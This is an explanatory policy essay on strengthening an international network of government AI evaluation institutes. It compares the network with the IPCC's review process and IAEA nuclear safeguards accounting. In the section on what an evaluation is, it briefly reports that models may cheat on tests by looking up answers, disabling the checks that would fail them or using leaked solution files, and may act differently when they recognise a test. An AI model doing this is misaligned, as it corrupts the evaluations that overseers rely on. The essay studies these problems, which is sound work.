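# How to design an international network of AI evaluation institutes, with lessons from the IPCC, the IAEA and Codex Alimentarius

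## What are AI evaluation institutes, and what does their network do?

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, chiefly to find out what they can do and how people might misuse them. The British government launched the first one in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Many have been called an "AI safety institute" or "AI security institute", but the names keep changing. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has had three names since 2024. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) as the Center for Advancing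 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members meet, compare methods, run some tests together and publish guidance. The Network has no founding treaty, cannot require companies to provide models, and gives only non-binding advice. Anyone who wants to strengthen it can learn from three older bodies that have dealt with similar problems for decades: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the nuclear inspectorate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the food-standards body Codex Alimentarius.

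### What an evaluation is

The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks presented to a model. For example, in July 2026 the British and American institutes tested how good Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes its results on ExploitBench, a test in which the model is given a software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack from start to finish. The score is the success rate, which the institutes plotted beside other models' scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

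A score like that depends a good deal on how hard the tester tried. The same model may do badly with one prompt and well with another, and it may succeed only on the fifth attempt or when the tester lets it reason for longer. The hosting provider can matter too, since two providers can serve nominally the same model with quite different abilities. Testers use the term elicitation for finding the right prompts and settings. They usually want to find the most a model can do, but the Network defines elicitation a little more widely, as finding the level of performance that matters to the question. A tester checking whether a model could help an attacker needs to see its best performance, while one checking whether it will answer customers' letters sensibly needs to see its ordinary performance.

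Elicitation can also make a score too high if a tester tunes the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because part of the score then reflects the tuning. The Network's members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for trying out prompts by hand, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result, which the tester should not look at until the tuning is over. They call the percentages a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of questions in each set usually matters more than its share.

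The same goes for the set that the tester holds back. Suppose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions that anyone can reuse) has 200 items and the tester keeps 50 for the end. A model that gets 30 of the 50 right scores 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. Another model that scores 70 per cent on those questions may well be no better.

Models may also cheat by searching for the answers online, disabling the checks that would have failed them, or using a solution file left in by mistake. They may behave differently when the wording suggests a test. Testers sometimes catch this because the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network regards measuring this unstated awareness as an open research problem.

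### What an institute adds to a company's own tests

AI companies test their own models before release, usually with more access than any outsider gets. The obvious reason for a government to test them again is that the companies have a financial stake in the results.

Another reason is that an institute can compare models from rival developers. AISI did this for hacking skills and found that two recent open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer could try to produce such a figure, but its competitors would have little reason to believe it.

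Governments also know things that companies don't. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from November 2024, describes a taskforce in which the American institute tests models with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security. Much of what those agencies know about weapons is presumably classified, so a company's own testers cannot check a model's answers against it.

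An institute is still part of a government, though, and can be quite close to its politics. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to bring the institute's leadership closer to decisions on AI. CAISSI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. The British institute, AISI, keeps further away from regulation. Its staff write in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they are "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and want to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort.

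### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on 21 May 2024. The statement ends with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". In a press release that day, the UK government described the agreement more firmly, saying it "committed nations to work together to launch" a network. The signatories also listed things they might do together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and exchanging evaluations or building them jointly.

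The Network's expected membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul and appeared to be members, but in September 2024 the American secretaries of state and commerce confirmed that the last place among the initial members would go to Kenya, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. China had attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but was "notable by its absence" from the list, in the words of Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. The Network launched in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was unchanged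 in July 2026.

The United States took the chair. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it then was, set out four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common best practices for testing, possibly with joint tests;
- guidance, including shared approaches to interpreting test results;
- inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

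Each of the four is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members say throughout that they "intend", "plan" or "hope" to do things. This wording suggests that the governments wanted to avoid firm commitments.

The members came to San Francisco with a first joint testing exercise and more than 11 million dollars in pledges from governments and charities for research on synthetic content, meaning the fake images, audio and text that AI can produce. They also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria are probably too general for any government to object to them, or for them to clearly rule out any risk assessment.

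The network changed its name a year later, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would take its present name, which omits the word "Safety", and concentrate on the science of measurement and evaluation. Britain became Network Coordinator, helping to shape the network's common work and, in 2026, leading the drafting of more detailed guidance.

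The British and American governments describe the purpose of this work differently. The British mainly emphasise trust, arguing that people will adopt AI if they trust it, and will trust it if somebody competent has tested it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American aims as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two accounts are compatible as long as every member of the network is an ally of the United States or at least on good terms with it.

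### What the members have agreed

The Network's first statement on method, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), lists eight points on which members agreed. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it. They should describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, choose whether to test a model's best or everyday performance, and check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts. They should also report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state how uncertain the results are, and consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures.

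A methods course in almost any experimental science would teach most of this in the first few weeks. Agreement on it among ten governments is worth having, but the five questions that the members left open are more revealing:

- Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, that is, a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm in the world?
- What should testers with limited money and time do first?
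- What should they publish, and what should they keep back because it could help someone cause harm?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should anyone test a whole AI system, meaning the model together with the software around it?

Three members have since each addressed a different one of the five questions in a paper. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the papers. The Singaporean institute wrote about testing systems. The Canadian one argued for being as open as possible while withholding material such as test questions on weapons and methods for defeating a model's protections. The French one, INESIA, advised testers with few resources to ask what decision a result will inform and what result would change it, and to start with light tests that show whether more thorough testing is worthwhile.

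The largest joint product so far is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document that the Network completed for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and especially for those new to the job. It covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, often using another language model. Its guidance runs from choosing a benchmark through elicitation to record-keeping and checking for errors. Much of the document builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST had already said in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

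The document's most useful idea for an international network concerns comparability. The Network distinguishes between how testers grade answers and how they obtain them. Grading should always follow the same criteria, because otherwise the comparison reflects differences between graders. But if the question is what each model is capable of, using an identical prompt for every model can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may hold another back. Two institutes that want comparable results therefore have to agree first on what they are asking, and then on which differences in procedure are legitimate.

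The members were candid about what they left out:

- **Agentic evaluations**, which test a model that uses tools and works through long tasks by itself. Many of the same practices apply, but such tests raise further problems of their own.
- **Safeguard tests**, or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's protections to find out whether they hold.
- **Propensity evaluations**, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as distinct from whether it can.
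- **Human uplift studies**, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with, say, an internet search.

Tests that need a specialist's judgement are also missing, and so is advice on building a new evaluation. The interpretation of results is left out as well, although shared approaches to interpreting tests were among the four priorities of 2024.

Starting with automated tests makes sense because they are inexpensive and easy to scale, and new evaluators will probably run them first. But this leaves out most of what a worried government would want to know. Assessing whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen requires testing uplift and safeguards, and assessing whether it would escape its developer's control requires testing agents and propensities. A high score on a multiple-choice virology test is weak evidence about the first risk and almost none about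 the second.

The Network plans to take up agents next. The United States moved first on uplift in November 2026, when CAISSI asked for public comment on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI is short for super intelligence. If the draft follows the same path as NIST AI 800-2, an American text will again be the starting point for an international one. This is efficient, and it also gives the member with the most developed drafts a large say in what counts as good practice.

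### What the Network lacks

The Network has no treaty. The Seoul statement and the mission statement record only intentions, so a member could stop taking part without breaking a promise.

The Network has no right of access to models either. Institutes test unreleased models when developers let them, and developers can change their minds. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that two of the leading companies might keep new models from the British institute. The Network also has no power to make decisions, so it cannot declare a model unsafe with any legal effect, settle a disagreement between two members' results, or require a company to use its methods.

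The most recent political support for the Network does not change this. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. They recognised the role that the Network "can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable", and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The developers also agreed to support independent evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Four of the Network's ten members signed (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), but the other six, including the United States, did not.

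### Three problems and three older bodies

A network in this position has three problems to solve. The first is technical credibility, which means that competent outsiders believe a body's findings are correct and that it reached them by sound methods. This is hard to establish because changing the prompt can change a model's score, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

The second is access to guarded information. Companies guard their unreleased models and trade secrets, and governments guard what they know about weapons. A tester with only a customer's access will miss a lot.

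A body has legitimacy when states, including rival states, accept that it treats them fairly and has the right to make its findings. A Chinese official would have reasons to dismiss the Kimi K3 test even if it was impeccable. Two Western institutes assessed a Chinese model's hacking skills, China has no seat in the Network, and one of the institutes' governments says it takes part to counter authoritarian influence.

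Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. A company will probably show more to a few friendly governments than to a large group that includes its own government's rivals.

The IPCC, the IAEA and Codex have each had to deal with all three, and between them they do the main jobs a stronger Network might take on. The IPCC assesses science, the IAEA inspects, and Codex sets standards.

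The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. The scientists who write its non-binding reports review published research on climate change and don't do new research. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is meant to review AI research in much the same way.

The IAEA dates from 1957 and has about 180 member states. It promotes the civilian use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards, a term that here has nothing to do with the protections developers build into AI models. States sign legally binding agreements that give inspectors rights of entry, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties without nuclear weapons to conclude one.

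The UN's food and health agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write food standards, such as the maximum pesticide residue allowed on an apple. More than 180 countries and the European Union belong to it. Its standards are formally voluntary, but since 1995 World Trade Organization rules have made them the reference point in food safety disputes, and a country that wants stricter limits on imports must be ready to justify them scientifically.

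## How does the IPCC get rival governments to accept its findings?

The IPCC involves governments at the beginning and end of each report, and scientists do most of the writing in between. By the time a report appears, Saudi Arabia and the Pacific island states have agreed to every line of a summary of perhaps 30 pages. They have agreed much more loosely to the thousands of pages it summarizes. That difference explains much of the IPCC's success and many of the complaints about it.

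### How a report comes about

*Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) sets out the steps. Experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The Panel, the member governments in session, then decides whether to go ahead with the report and settles its scope, schedule and budget. Governments can try to keep out subjects they dislike even at this stage. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, reports that delegates have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines.

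Governments also nominate authors, as do outside organisations with observer status. The elected scientists who lead each of the three working groups (on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, or cutting emissions) choose among the nominees and can pick people whom nobody nominated. Each chapter's authors should hold a range of scientific views, and normally two or more should come from developing countries.

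The authors then assess existing research, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments or industry if they check the quality themselves, but not blogs or social media. They must record any scientifically valid view that they can't reconcile with the consensus.

Two rounds of review follow. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, while governments receive it only for information. Governments and experts both comment on the second draft, and each government has to send a single set of comments, so its ministries must first agree among themselves. Governments later comment once more, on the summary alone.

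Each chapter also has two to four review editors, whose job is to make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects real controversies. They don't write or review the chapter themselves, and they report in writing to the governments. Drafts stay confidential until the report is final. The IPCC then publishes them with the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check whether the authors brushed aside an objection.

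The 2021 volume on physical science shows the scale of the work. According to the IPCC, experts drafted the outline in May 2017 and governments approved it that September, but governments did not approve the volume's summary until the summer of 2021. The IPCC counts 234 experts from 64 countries, of whom 198 were authors and 36 were review editors. They worked through some 14,000 publications. By the IPCC's count, reviewers sent 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the last government round, for a total of 78,007, or nearly 400 for each author. The comments came from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, so about three-quarters of the member governments sent none.

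### Approval and acceptance

At the end of the IPCC process, governments *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, which means they discuss it and agree on it line by line. They *accept* the full report, which means they regard it as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through it line by line. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the cover carries a note that the working group has accepted the report "but not approved in detail".

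An approval session usually lasts a week. De Pryck describes delegates going through the draft on a screen with tracked changes while the authors sit on a podium. If delegates object to a sentence, the authors suggest another wording. If a few still object, they meet the authors in an informal "huddle" at the back of the room. If many still object, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the full meeting, and it passes when nobody asks to speak.

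The authors have a good deal of power in that room. The summary must agree with the chapters, and the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' consent. So a determined government can often soften or remove a sentence, but would find it very hard to insert a false one. The authors can also threaten to resign. De Pryck retells how governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary when the authors said they would resign. The two sides reached agreement the next day.

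The IPCC's consensus rule does not quite give each government a veto. In the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013), governments agree to use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail, dissenters can have their views explained and recorded, in the report itself if the dispute is scientific. Dissenters seldom want their countries named in a summary, though, and usually prefer a note in the minutes. Governments can also agree to delete the disputed passage.

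Once governments approve the summary, authors may have to change the chapters to match it, though they must list the changes. This is backwards, because the summary is supposed to follow from the chapters, and a sceptic could reasonably object.

### Confidence and likelihood

Much of the argument in these sessions is about how strongly to state a finding, and the IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for that. *Confidence* describes how well supported a finding is. Authors judge the evidence and how far the experts agree, and then choose one of five levels from very low to very high. *Likelihood* is a probability, which authors give when they can put a number on an outcome. The main terms are these:

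| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2021 volume, for example, estimated that human activity had warmed the planet's surface by 1.07°C by 2010–2019, with a "likely" range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. "Likely" means there is at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure falls in that range.

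The vocabulary also helps diplomats. A delegate who thinks a claim is too strong can argue for "medium confidence" instead of trying to delete the whole sentence, and the authors can answer by pointing to the evidence. One fault of the scale is that "likely" covers any probability from 66 to 100 per cent, so a reader can't tell whether a claim is 70 or 95 per cent probable.

### What governments took out

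The best-known deletions came in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of the mitigation volume. The draft sorted countries into four income groups to show where emissions were growing. Saudi Arabia objected, with support from India, Egypt, Venezuela and several others, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that cited sources close to the talks. The groups were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and many did not want a scientific report to suggest a new way of dividing the burden. They also fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty, had worked.

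Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), who all contributed to the volume, argued in *Political implications of data presentation* that critics who complained of government overreach oversimplified the dispute. China only joined the upper-middle-income group in 2010. Sorting countries by their 2005 incomes instead moves much of the decade's growth in emissions to the lower-middle-income group, and a reader might then conclude that those countries need money and technology. GPS Daily quoted Fleurbaey as saying that both versions were "equally faithful to the underlying data". The objectors had their own interests, but they also had a point, since no grouping of countries was neutral.

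Other authors were angrier, and some said the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the volume, wrote in The Philosophers' Magazine (2014) that the longer Technical Summary, which governments do not approve line by line, was "fuller and more reliable". Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, took a middle position. He argued, in a passage quoted at the time by the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the approved summary "remains scientifically credible" because the authors had kept it consistent with the report.

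In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021), De Pryck also studied the synthesis report that the IPCC published later in 2014 to draw the volumes together. De Pryck found that authors and governments agreed on the document as a whole, not on its individual statements, because each side wanted its own perspective somewhere in the text. A government may therefore accept a sentence because it got what it wanted elsewhere. De Pryck also found that the resulting text tends to present climate change as a problem without politics.

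Governments have some influence earlier too. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examined government comments on the most recent mitigation summary and found that a government's edits were more likely to be accepted when one of the authors shared its nationality. Publishing the comments makes this kind of study possible but evidently doesn't remove the bias.

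### Does approval bind governments or dilute the text?

Defenders of approval argue that governments find it hard to dispute a text they have agreed to word by word. Dubash and colleagues thought the process worth keeping because it sets the IPCC's reports apart from the many other technical reports. Campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in court, and the UN's biodiversity panel has copied the procedure. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some give the authors a needed "reality check".

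Critics argue that the IPCC gets governments to agree by making its findings vaguer. In the IPCC's early years, observers recorded many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to turn the discussion towards the remaining uncertainties. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that in 2023 major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary of the latest synthesis report. Authors may also censor themselves before governments comment on a draft, and a log of comments won't show what they left out.

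Approving a report commits governments to less than defenders of the process suggest. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated in the minutes that it did not endorse all its findings. A few weeks later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. There is no way to test whether governments would have behaved worse without the approval process, and its imitation by other bodies is only weak evidence that it works.

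Still, the material that governments cut from the summary usually survives in the chapters, which limits the damage from dilution. The disputes of 2014 were about responsibility, namely who emits and whose treaty failed. An AI institute's findings nearly always raise questions of responsibility too, because a test result concerns a particular company's model, made in a particular country. Line-by-line government approval would therefore probably work worse for test results than for climate physics.

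### The glacier error

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was in a part of a report that governments had accepted but not approved line by line. The chapter on Asia in its 2007 volume on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, and called the likelihood "very high". The date, which was far too early, came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a news magazine story. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage, but the chapter's authors didn't deal with the comments properly and the review editors didn't make them do so.

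The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. In a statement that February, the IPCC (2010) defended its procedures and said their integrity came from balanced author teams, comprehensive use of the literature, independently monitored review, and word-by-word approval of summaries. At least two of these four safeguards had just failed, and word-by-word approval could not have caught the error because the claim never reached the summary.

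The IPCC and the UN then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the procedures. The council reported on 31 August 2010 that the process had worked well overall. But it wanted review editors to use their authority, and it found that authors had sometimes expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence. It also recommended stricter handling of unpublished sources, an executive committee to run the organisation between sessions, and a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC had lacked for more than 20 years.

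Governments adopted most of the recommendations that October and worked out the details at later meetings, according to the IPCC. One result was a protocol for handling errors. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the scientists now leading the working group. If they think it needs action, they consult the original authors. If those authors deny the error, a small group reviews the matter again, and if that doesn't settle it, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. Most of these steps have a limit of two months. When the people involved cannot agree on a correction, the IPCC can publish a "contested erratum" acknowledging the disagreement.

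The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to introduce newer research or reopen a difference of opinion. Without that limit, opponents of a finding could report it as an error.

### Who takes part, and who can hold things up

Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part in the IPCC, but members do not take part equally. Developing countries and former communist economies supplied 41 per cent of the experts for the 2021 volume, yet researchers writing in a Carbon Brief guest post found that 99.95 per cent of its cited references were in English. They estimated that only 11 were in other languages. De Pryck notes that a small group of countries generally dominates the approval sessions.

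Governments have argued for nearly three years over when the three working groups should publish their volumes of the seventh assessment, and the stated issue is again capacity. One camp wants all three volumes out in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing at least one volume later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa. Their side argues that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. But developing countries are on both sides of the dispute, and a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

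The slower camp's argument has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even on the fastest of the four proposed timetables, only the physical-science volume would appear before then. But a later date also suits a government that would prefer not to have the mitigation volume available during the stocktake, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

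The Addis Ababa session was the sixth at which governments failed to agree, and it ended without a budget. They met again online in December 2026 and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". They postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned that governments had to decide before the end of 2026 for the volumes to come out by the end of 2028, so the governments that wanted the faster timetable have probably lost. Before the online meeting, more than 30 African countries had written about unreliable electricity and internet connections. Fewer than ten managed to take part, a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief.

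The IPCC's principles allow governments to settle procedural questions under the rules of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes. Governments have kept seeking consensus instead, which lets a minority get its way by holding out.

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other bodies as soon as possible (Federal Register, 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*). That November the administration stayed away from the annual UN climate summit for the second year running, as Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations can nominate them and working groups can invite them directly. Since membership is open to every UN member, a later president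 could presumably rejoin easily. So the IPCC can continue without a major power, though it loses that government's money and its approval of the summaries.

### What an AI network could copy

The Network could adopt several of the IPCC's practices without a treaty, a multi-year reporting cycle, or requiring governments to approve its findings.

Logging review comments would be the easiest IPCC practice to adopt. Before publishing a joint test, the institutes could send a confidential draft to the model's developer and to members that had not taken part, then publish the comments and their replies with the report. They would have to withhold anything that could help an attacker. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, such a log would have let a Chinese expert read the developer's objections and the testers' replies.

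A review editor from a third institute could check that the testers had dealt with the serious comments. The glacier chapter also had review editors, so appointing one is not enough. The editor needs time to read the testers' replies, a duty to report in writing, and the right to delay publication.

The distinction between confidence and likelihood would suit AI tests well. The confidence interval around a model's score doesn't measure whether the testers found the right prompts or whether the model was holding back. Testers could report the interval and add that they have low confidence that the score shows the best the model can do. A shared confidence scale would let readers compare such statements across institutes.

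An error protocol would have to distinguish a score that was wrong when it was measured, perhaps because a solution file had leaked into the test, from one that a more skilled tester beats six months later. Evaluators would need to correct the first score and run a new test, with a new date, for the second. The IPCC's two-month steps would be too slow if companies or ministers were about to act on the result.

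The Network also needs conflict-of-interest rules, and the IPCC's example is only partly useful. Under the IPCC's 2011 policy, authors disclose financial and other interests that could affect their work, but holding a strong opinion does not in itself count as a conflict. Institutes could apply that policy directly to a tester who owns shares in an AI company or hopes to work for one. They would also need rules for their own conflicts as organizations, because employees' disclosures would not show that an institute depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the developer's next model.

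## What gives nuclear inspectors' findings their authority?

An IAEA inspection report is about one country and may accuse its government of hiding nuclear material, yet that government can't bargain over the wording as governments in the IPCC can. Most governments accept the results anyway. Nearly all of them agreed to inspection long before anyone suspected them of anything. The inspectors also take their own measurements and leave others to decide what to do about a bad result.

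### The legal chain

The IAEA's Statute allows the agency to apply safeguards but doesn't oblige members to accept them. Safeguards began as a condition of nuclear trade. A country that supplied a reactor or fuel wanted assurance that the buyer would not use it for weapons, as Trevor Findlay explains in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on what older institutions can teach about AI. The early agreements covered only specified facilities or materials. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still have agreements of this type.

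The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to make safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Since the early 1970s, the IAEA has used a standard text for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Under this text, the state accepts safeguards on nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities within its territory", so it can't choose which plants to open. Inspectors check for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody has diverted the material to nuclear explosives, so they have no mandate to investigate, say, a missile programme.

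By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Only three parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons still lacked the safeguards agreement it requires.

A state consents to inspections once and owes access from then on, even if a later government regrets it. It can leave the treaty on three months' notice, but leaving is conspicuous. An AI developer, by contrast, can refuse to give an institute access to its next model.

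### Checking what a state declares

A state first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, how much, and where, and describes the design of its facilities. Inspectors then visit to count and weigh items, take measurements and collect samples for laboratories. Because they can't always be at every plant, they put tamper-evident seals on containers and leave cameras running. An intact seal usually saves them from measuring the contents again. If they go too long without being able to check the seals and cameras, they lose "continuity of knowledge" and have to re-establish how much material there is. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, according to IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, inspectors on any return to Iran would first check whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

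The agency does this work with a fairly small staff. It has roughly 200 inspectors, besides analysts and technicians, according to Findlay. They spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That is about 70 days per inspector. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The United States pays up to a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

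Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. Their unit is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing within a set time, called the *timeliness goal*. For highly enriched uranium, this is one month, as the IAEA (2026) reminded Iran.

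### Why accounting is not enough

Material accounting is a kind of stocktaking. Over a given period, inspectors and plant operators work out:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The amount of plutonium unaccounted for at a plant is almost never exactly zero, even when none has been diverted, because nobody can perfectly measure the plutonium in pipes, acid solutions and scrap.

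Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. A significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, is 8 kilograms. If the operator secretly removed that much, the loss would be only a tenth of the uncertainty.

If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation of a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when about 132 kilograms seem to be missing (1.645 × 80). The theft of 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6. The operator would have to take about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft. To have the same chance of detecting the theft of one significant quantity, they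 would need measurements more than 30 times as precise.

They could draw up the balance every month instead. The plant would handle about 667 kilograms between balances, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kilograms, so a sudden large theft would be much easier to spot. But a patient operator could take two-thirds of a kilogram a month and have a significant quantity within the year. A badly calibrated instrument also makes the same error every month, so the errors don't cancel out.

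Inspectors therefore put cameras and seals on the routes by which plutonium could leave, and they check that the plant matches its declared design, with no undeclared pipes. They make some visits at short notice. None of these measures has to measure plutonium to within 8 kilograms, and an operator would need to defeat several of them at once.

### Judging the state as a whole

A group of IAEA specialists also maps the routes each state could take to a bomb, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA checks short routes and those involving the most sensitive material more often and more intensively. Several levels of management review the plan for these checks before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

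States with similar agreements can therefore face quite different amounts of inspection. The IAEA maintains that this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination", though a country with a large nuclear industry may disagree. To keep its judgements consistent, the agency uses a model of a secret plant with standard processing times. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped develop these methods. Rival states could agree on how long it takes to process a significant quantity of material, even if they would not agree on a verdict about Iran.

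Once a year the IAEA publishes its conclusions in a safeguards statement. They depend heavily on whether a state has an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, tabulated the conclusions for 2024, which come to this:

| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (INFCIRC/153) with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
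| The same, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
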